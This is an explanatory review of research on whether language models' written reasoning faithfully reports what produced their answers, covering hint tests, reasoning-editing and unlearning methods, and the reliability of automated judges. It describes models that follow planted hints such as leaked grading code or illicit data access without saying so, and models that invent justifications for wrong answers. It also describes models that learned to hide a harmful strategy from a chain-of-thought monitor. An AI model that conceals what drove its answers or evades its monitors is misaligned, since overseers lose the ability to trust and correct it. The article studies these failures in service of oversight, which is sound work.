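# Recovering the reasoning that language models use but do not report

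## When does a language model use something it does not say?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The strongest models now write out some working before they answer. This working sometimes describes how the model reached its answer, as readers naturally assume, but a model can also follow a clue that it never mentions, or add two numbers by one method and describe another. Researchers have built tests for whether written reasoning matches what produced an answer, and tools that try to recover what the writing leaves out.

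### From prompt to answer

The fragments are tokens: a token may be a whole word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer and text position. No layer starts afresh. It reads the activation it receives, computes a correction and adds that on, so with $x_l$ for the activation entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ for the layer's computation,

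$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. The formula shows only one text position, but in a real model $f_l$ can also use the activations at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

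A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out when each step needs the result of the one before. A model can get around this limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. The reasoning it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that $c^2 = 25 + 144 = 169$, that $c$ is 13, and that the sides add up to 30 cm. A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. A single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, according to OpenAI's developer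 guide *Reasoning models*.

Information passes from one position to the next through activations as well as written tokens. Attention draws on the activations at earlier positions, which in a large model consist of thousands of numbers for every layer, while a written token is one choice from a vocabulary. The activations can therefore carry a lot of information that affects the answer but is never written down.

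### Five ways for a reason to go missing

In the most familiar case, a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares this to a student who is slipped a note with the answer before an exam, then explains the choice on the exam paper without mentioning the note. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered D to a multiple-choice question. When fake metadata pointing to C was added to the prompt, the model switched to C and did not mention the metadata in its reasoning.

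A model can also hold knowledge that it does not state. For example, its activations might represent a question as coming from a published test, while its text treats the question as an ordinary request. The answer might have been the same without that information. Researchers call whatever a model holds internally "latent knowledge", whether or not the model states it.

A language model can also compute steps that it does not write down. Barez and colleagues describe an example that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, some features worked like a rough lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") while others did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

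Training can also teach a model to conceal information, even when nobody intends it. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which the training reward depended partly on whether a monitor found problems in the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing a harmful strategy. Other researchers deliberately train models to conceal information so they can test which methods recover it.

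Unstated reasoning is easy to confuse with reasoning that the model wrote but the reader cannot see. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its current models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and the newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers an optional summary, and Google's thought summaries for Gemini are "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". The practice goes back to OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison interpreted one of the company's reasons as not wanting other models trained on the reasoning. Models with openly available weights are different. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its gpt-oss models to return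 the raw text unless the user opts out.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a summary of a model's reasoning keeps the key ideas. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer may have to work with by its closeness to the computation: the activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that a user finally reads. They warn that each step away from the computation can lose information. A summary might drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was, and might make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but the possibility alone makes a summary unreliable evidence about the model, because if a clue is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the reasoning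 model or the summarizing model left it out.

### What counts as a faithful account

Faithfulness is how accurately stated reasoning reports what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, applied the term to explanations of every kind and distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a convincing derivation that used a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hinted answer.

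Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. The written steps must matter, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The answer must depend on those steps, and not on some other factor that the steps only rationalize. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. And the reasoning should be sound. This last condition fits poorly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately, and it would be odd to call that report unfaithful.

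The triangle problem shows how a model's answer can fail to follow from its stated steps. If the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" is added to the prompt, a model may use the Pythagorean theorem as before and then answer 32 cm. Every step but the last is correct, but none of them explains where the 32 came from.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would pass a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation approximates the process it explains, so it loses information, and the loss will show on some input. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree instead, perhaps separately for each task or type of input.

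Legibility requires only that a person can read the text and follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures it together with coverage, which is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model graded the chains of thought that five reasoning models wrote on hard problems they had solved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. In Anthropic's experiments with planted clues, R1 mentioned the clue 39% of the time. The set-ups differ, but these results would be compatible even on identical questions, because a chain of thought can lead a reader to the right answer without showing how the model reached it.

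Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect the behaviour that matters. An incomplete chain of thought can still be very useful for this. Emmons and colleagues imagine one in which a model plans to lie to a user to get root access, which gives complete control of the user's computer. A monitor needs to read only that plan to detect the problem, however much else the text leaves out.

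How well monitoring works also depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models 59 analyses of possible security holes, written by the open model DeepSeek-14B. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling everything correct would have matched 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters inside a string caused an overflow, which is impossible because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human judges working from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not hopeless. The jury's failure doesn't show whether DeepSeek-14B's reasoning was faithful.

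### Why nobody can simply look it up

Anyone who runs an open model can save every number in a forward pass, but there is no known way to read that record as reasoning. Emmons and colleagues give this as the reason that faithfulness cannot be measured directly. On the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability team writes of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

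One difficulty is that a model can follow several routes to an answer at once, and many features share the same numbers. A chain of thought presents steps in sequence and usually describes only one route. Barez and colleagues suggest that, to find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a root-finding procedure and match the question to similar ones from training. If either the recall or the procedure would have been enough by itself, it is not obvious what the true reason was.

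Reading an explanation more carefully reveals little about whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there are no correct answers to train on. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind a prediction, but picks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but none of the highlights would show how the model made its prediction. Readers can detect some unfaithful reasoning when the text is inconsistent, but a coherent text gives no such sign. For example, if a model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 and later uses 13 without comment, it has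 corrected itself without reporting the correction.

So the evidence has to be indirect, and one way to get it is to change the input. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes the now-standard hint test. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a clue. If the answer changes, the clue must have played a part, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The test covers only the cause that the researchers planted, so a model that mentions the clue may still be leaving out something else.

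Another way is to change the written reasoning. Researchers delete part of the chain of thought or insert a mistake, restart the model from the edited text and check whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt $P$ to answer $A$, one through the chain of thought, $P \to C \to A$, and a shortcut, $P \to A$. The model may ignore $C$ even when it contains everything the answer needs. If the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model did not need that step. A changed answer is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the answer may have changed because the text was unusual rather than because the step was missing.

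Researchers can also read the activations with a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from them) or by translating them into words. But activations can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. To show an effect, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

Finally, researchers can train a known secret into a model and see which methods recover it. This gives them a correct answer to check the methods against, which they otherwise lack. But the case is artificial, and a secret trained into a model on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arose unnoticed.

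Each approach relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Agreement between methods that could fail for different reasons is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on any one of them.

### Why rewarding right answers does not secure honest reports

It would be convenient if training on hard problems fixed all this as a side effect. The training objective gives little reason to expect so. In the plainest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model responds to a prompt $P$ with a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average reward

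$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,A)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid P)}\big[R(P,A)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over responses. The reward $R$ depends on the answer. $C$ does not appear in it. Two chains of thought that end in the same right answer earn the same reward, even if one reports the computation and the other is a story built around a clue.

Training affects the chain of thought indirectly. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, attempts with useful written steps succeed more often, so training reinforces them. Emmons and colleagues rely on this effect when they score only hard tasks. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more in it. The rate at which the model mentioned planted clues initially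 rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for wrong answers that matched a planted clue, whether or not it mentioned the clue. The model learned to follow the clue more than 99% of the time. In most test settings it mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases, and it often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

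Trainers can reward accurate reports only if they know which reports are accurate, and nobody knows that outside of planted cases. They can always reward reasoning that looks good to a monitor, but the models in Baker's experiment learned to hide what they were doing when trained with that reward.

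## How often do models leave out what swayed their answer?

Published hint-test results for one model, DeepSeek-R1, range from 39% to 95%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers word the hint and who judges the result.

### Counting the omissions

Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, with a hint pointing to an option that the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to that option, another language model usually checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. The count excludes questions on which the model keeps its first answer or switches to another option.

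Some of the switches are luck. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions with no clue in either prompt, and nobody can blame a chain of thought for leaving out a clue that did nothing. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's 2025 experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore corrected the raw rate for chance. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, restate their score, which in simpler notation is

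$$F = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m}{s},\; 1\right\}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, $m$ is the number of those whose chain of thought credits the hint, and $\alpha$ is the share of the switches that the hint really caused. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, but the switches to unhinted options give an estimate. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option and $q$ the share on which it moves to any other. A question with $n$ options has $n-2$ that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If lucky switches spread evenly, each option attracts $q/(n-2)$ of them, the hinted option included, so

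$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}.$$

In an invented example, a model answers 400 questions with four options each. With the hint added, 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the other two. Then $p = 0.25$, $q = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 1 - 0.10/(2 \times 0.25) = 0.8$, so the hint caused about 80 of the 100 switches. If the model credits the hint in 20 of the 100 chains of thought, the raw rate is 20% and the corrected rate is 25%.

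The assumption of an even spread fails when the hint is correct. A correct hint can change the model's answer only on questions it first got wrong, and a second attempt at such a question is more likely to produce the right answer than another wrong one. When asked again without a hint, Claude Opus 4.1 gave the right answer about 31% of the time on questions it had missed. The formula attributes these corrections to the hint, which makes the model look less faithful than it is.

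### Results from 2023 and 2025

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested models that are now obsolete. They took BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and biased the prompts in ways such as giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the bias changed the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

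Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, with six kinds of hint. The first four were an answer suggested by a person, an apparent earlier answer from the model itself, a visual mark on the option, and metadata around the question that contained the answer. The last two were more troubling: a snippet of grading code that revealed the expected answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and could decide for itself whether to use what it found.

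Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the class of hints that included the unauthorized access, Anthropic reports 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, so the models also differed in which kinds of hints they tended to leave out. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the team's own summary of the study, reports a lower rate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects at a generally easier level. The relative drop was 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

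When Chen and colleagues trained a model on hard problems, the rate again levelled off lower on GPQA than on MMLU. They also rewarded a model for following wrong hints. Anthropic illustrates this experiment with a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

Chen and colleagues concluded that reading chains of thought can reveal bad behaviour during training and testing but cannot rule it out. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of disclosing an illegitimate shortcut each time it takes one. If it takes the shortcut in 20 separate runs, the chance that it discloses it at least once is over 99%. If a model with the same disclosure rate does something harmful only once, the chance of catching it is 25%.

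These rates look poor, but they were better than those of older models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans tested seven types of cue and reported a rate of 59% for R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

### Newer models still follow hints

For a while, the test seemed to have stopped working. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card, its report on the models' capabilities and safety, that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. That autumn, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic called such tests unworkable because recent models no longer misbehaved in the way the tests required.

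A researcher at Anthropic pointed out that this was a mistake. In 2026 a team repeated the test on thirty models (ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight). People designed the experiments and an automated system ran them. Each question came with a right or wrong hint that followed Chen and colleagues' wording. All thirty models still followed hints, including wrong ones. The newer Claude models followed them less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, but far more than "hardly at all".

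Models have changed in which hints they follow. A user's wrong suggestion has almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas leaked grading code sways it more than any other hint. The visual mark, which no instruction explains, still sways it on 24% of the questions where the mark points to a wrong option. So the Claude 4 card was defensible about some settings, but the later cards generalized too far.

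All thirty models credited the hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model given a correct hint can also write a sound derivation of the answer, and the judge then has trouble deciding whether the answer depended on the hint. Counting every mention of the hint shrinks the gap to 21 points. Another part comes from models reaching the right answer by luck rather than through the hint. Dropping every question that a model ever got right in repeated attempts without the hint reduces the gap to 19 points under the original scoring. Some of the difference therefore seems real, although the results for correct hints rest on small samples, often a few dozen questions per model.

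Many other studies plant only wrong hints, but outside an experiment, a leaked answer key is usually right. These studies may therefore overstate how often models disclose that they used a leaked key, which is the case that would worry an examiner most.

The team could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had found, and nobody has explained why. Two companies that host the model gave matching results, so a faulty copy is an unlikely cause. When R1 did follow a hint, it acknowledged doing so far more often than in the 2025 results. The choice of judge seems to explain at least part of this second difference. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, judged R1's transcripts, the share rated faithful was close to the published 39%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated many more of the same transcripts faithful.

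The judge saw only summaries of the reasoning for all the GPT and Gemini models in the set and for the latest Claude models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely credited them, but the summaries may have left out acknowledgments that were in the full reasoning.

### Twelve models with readable reasoning

Open-weight models let researchers read the full reasoning instead of a summary. Young tested twelve of them, from nine developers, on 300 MMLU questions and 198 from GPQA. Each question was asked once without a hint and six times with different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they credited the hint in 69.7% of these cases, a figure not corrected for chance. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

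R1 scored 74.8%. Young's hints were blunter and harder to overlook than the 2025 ones, which probably made R1 more likely to mention them. The grader hint was a plain sentence instead of a code snippet, and the unauthorized-access hint explicitly told the model to use the information.

Model size explained little of the variation in scores. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and across all twelve models the number of active parameters accounted for about 7% of the variation. Young credits training methods and model family instead. That is plausible, but the twelve models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

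Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained one, compared with 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but a simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

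### What the judge counts as credit

Young then scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first was a list of 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. In the second, three language models voted on whatever the patterns had missed. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 by itself, deciding whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The results, in Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The overall figures hide larger disagreements about particular hints:

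| Hint | What the prompt contained | Claude Sonnet 4 | Patterns, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A statement of what the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | An answer from a database entered without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

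For the professor's opinion, the pattern-based method counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet counted only two that the pattern-based method did not. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed because the patterns detect mentions of the opinion, whereas Sonnet looked for a statement that the answer depended on it. A model can write that a professor favours option B, then argue for B on other grounds without ever saying that the professor's view influenced its answer.

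A transcript from the thirty-model study shows how hard that second judgement can be. R1 had to choose the next step for a competent patient who refuses insulin, and leaked grading code pointed to seeking a legal guardian. R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect the refusal. It wrote that the code pointed to a different answer, that it should not rely on the code, and that it might have misjudged the case. It then answered that the hospital should seek a guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful, because the reasoning mentions the code and the answer changes to match it. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful, because R1 argued against using the code in its reasoning. Opus 4.8's judgement seems better supported, but there is no answer key to check it against.

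The choice of judge can also change which model looks most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pattern-based method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. Young recommends reporting a range across several methods. In Young's data, R1's range is 74.8% to 94.8%.

Checking a judge against human labels can mislead if the only measure is how often they agree. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used the open model gpt-oss-20b as a judge and found that it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the chains of thought it marked as crediting the hint did so, and it identified 31% of those that did. When few chains of thought credit a hint, a judge can agree with people most of the time by nearly always answering no.

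### Does an omission make the account false?

Zaman and Srivastava mainly object to calling a model's explanation unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. They argue that, since any account of a model's computation leaves something out, the hint test measures whether the model reports a known influence. This is useful to know, but it is a narrower question than whether the explanation matches the computation.

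To separate incomplete reports from unfaithful ones, they had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts that followed the hint also mention it, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made almost no difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models were often using the hint but ran out of space to mention it.

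The rise alone is weak evidence for this. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts, independently each time, would also reach about 0.89 after 16 attempts. The difference between hints is better evidence, as Zaman and Srivastava say, because something about the hint evidently determines whether a model can report it at all. But the judge with 36% precision marked the attempts, and more attempts give it more chances to mark a mention that isn't there. Anyone overseeing a model in use also normally sees one chain of thought, so a mention in the fifteenth of sixteen attempts does not help much.

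*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* makes a related argument. It argues that statements in a chain of thought mostly serve to advance the reasoning, and "a professor thinks it's B" may not help with the steps that follow. On this view, the model leaves out the hint because mentioning it would serve no purpose, rather than to conceal it. It also argues that many unfaithful chains of thought are more than after-the-fact rationalizations. Researchers can test this by editing the written reasoning.

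This dispute is partly about how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues make completeness one of their conditions for it, whereas Luo and colleagues distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. The hint test can detect only incompleteness.

Luo and colleagues also report recent scores for two small models. When the hint was a user's stated preference, Qwen3.5-9B had a chance-corrected score of 22.5% and Gemma-4-12B had one of 12%. Adding an instruction to ignore the user's opinion lowered those scores to 1.9% and zero. The instruction may have given a model that still followed the opinion more reason not to mention it, though Luo and colleagues did not test that. Their remedy is to remove from the question anything the explanation doesn't credit, then ask again. An uncredited hint then cannot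 affect the second answer, provided that a helper model has correctly identified everything to remove. This changes the answer to fit the explanation, so it is better suited to information the answer should ignore, such as a hint or a job applicant's gender, than to information it should use.

### Contradictions with no planted hint

All these hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the influences present in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time.

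If a model answers yes both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, at least one answer must be wrong, and its two arguments cannot both be sound. Arcuschin and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that in such cases a bias towards yes or no decides the answer and the model then finds an argument for it, which they call implicit post-hoc rationalization. The rate was as high as 13% among models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

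These rates are not comparable with the 39% and 25% from the hint tests. Chen and colleagues considered only cases in which an outside influence had changed the answer, and measured how often the models' accounts left it out. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among ordinary questions, most of which probably involve no strong bias. Their method also misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent. The low rates therefore show only that such contradictions are rare in these models.

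Swapping a detail can expose other influences. Luo and colleagues reproduce an older example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When only the genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. None of its explanations credited gender in either version. Some cited the older candidate's experience, but the example shows this only when that candidate was the woman GPT-3.5 had chosen. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the example is useful mainly because the swap reveals an influence that nobody had to add.

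### Hints that take work to use

The most serious objection to the hint test, raised in a comment posted under *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, is that its hints are too easy. "The answer is C" needs no working out, so a model can use it within a single forward pass without writing anything about it. The plans that people most want to catch, such as behaving well during training to avoid modification, would take many dependent steps, and a model might be unable to carry them out without writing them down. A low score on easy hints is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such plans.

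METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the objection in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Some clues were so complex that a model needed its chain of thought to use them. When a model used one of these clues, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect it, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

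Part of that result is close to guaranteed, because a model that can use a clue only by writing must write something when it uses the clue. The writing was also readable enough for a monitor to recognize, which was not guaranteed.

An experiment by Emmons and colleagues had suggested the same thing but covered only Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) extended it to eleven models from six families. It compared simple hints with coded ones, using 60 GPQA questions per model, chosen from those the model could answer correctly at least half the time. A coded hint might number the alphabet from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

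With simple hints, every model followed the hint without disclosing it more often than it picked the same option without the hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 figure calls for some caution because OpenAI withholds the model's raw reasoning. With coded hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the decoding.

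Dhoot and Hao acknowledge two possible explanations for the drop: the models may have been unable to decode the hints, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint that took effort. A second experiment makes the first explanation less likely. When told to decode five families of hint, nearly every model got nearly every one right as long as it could write. Without writing, the results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could work out the remainder of a product of two long numbers, but most of the others could not. One model may therefore have to show its work to use a hint that another can use without mentioning it, and the number of hints that models can use without mentioning them can be expected to grow as models improve.

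So far, models mostly haven't used their ability to decode hints silently. Dhoot and Hao found that unmentioned use of the hint never exceeded 30% in any combination of model and hint family, even where the model had this ability. They suspect that training has made models inclined to write such things out, and warn that training against a monitor could remove that inclination. Neither their experiment nor METR's tested a model that needs to write out its reasoning but has learned to do so in a form that no monitor can read.

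## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A hint test changes the question and checks whether the change shows up in the written reasoning. It cannot show whether the reasoning affected the answer. To test that, researchers keep the question the same and alter the chain of thought. If the model gives the same answer however they alter it, the model did not need that reasoning to reach the answer.

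### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking out

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model was a long-obsolete Anthropic chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. It wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning per question on eight multiple-choice tasks.

In their simplest test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at once. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers point out that reasoning the model didn't need may still be accurate, because a model can settle on an answer first and then correctly explain why it is right. A changed answer suggests that the model had not yet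 settled on one, although the abrupt cut itself may have caused the change.

Next, they had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the altered sentence, or it may have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it.

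Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether a model stores information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would not notice it. If the model does not do this, its answer should stay the same after the rewording. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the start of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model then finished it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model needed little information from the exact wording. A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because a careless paraphrase can also lose content. A model that ignores its reasoning would also keep its accuracy, so this result does not show that the model uses its reasoning.

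Finally, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Each extra token gives the model another forward pass, so the dots might help even though they have no meaning. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, which is evidence that the model was not using the extra passes for unwritten reasoning. Other researchers replace the reasoning with dots simply to check whether the answer stays the same without it.

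Lanham and colleagues found little sign that models depend more on their written reasoning in tasks where it improves accuracy more. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

### Unlearning a step

If a fact disappears from the text, the model may still know it and fill the gap. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the knowledge from the model itself. For each sentence of reasoning, they took a copy of the model and briefly trained it to find that sentence less likely, adjusting only the part of each layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then asked the copy the same question and had it answer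 without writing anything first. With $y$ for the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ for the answer after unlearning step $i$, the reasoning counts as faithful if

$$y^{(i)} \neq y \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

Imprecise unlearning could change a model's answers just by damaging the model overall. As a check, each copy answered 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same. Scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

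Across four small models and four datasets, making a model unlearn a step of its written reasoning changed its answer in 22% to 71% of cases. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases, and was less effective than unlearning in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning figure as a lower bound on faithfulness, because when the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach that answer.

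The bound holds only if each answer changed because the model lost a reason it was using, which is doubtful for some steps. In one example, the unlearned sentence stated the answer, and unlearning it made that answer less probable. Training a model against "the answer is B" will tend to make B less likely however the model arrived at it. The test also applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, so the model did not need the text to answer them. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the model draws on knowledge its reasoning mentions, but not that writing the reasoning produced the answer.

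### When the answer settles

Researchers can also cut the reasoning off at many points to estimate when the model's answer becomes fixed. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the reasoning so far. The first stopped the model and forced it to answer. The second used a probe to read the coming answer from the model's activations. The third used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text and reported whether the reasoning had reached a final answer yet.

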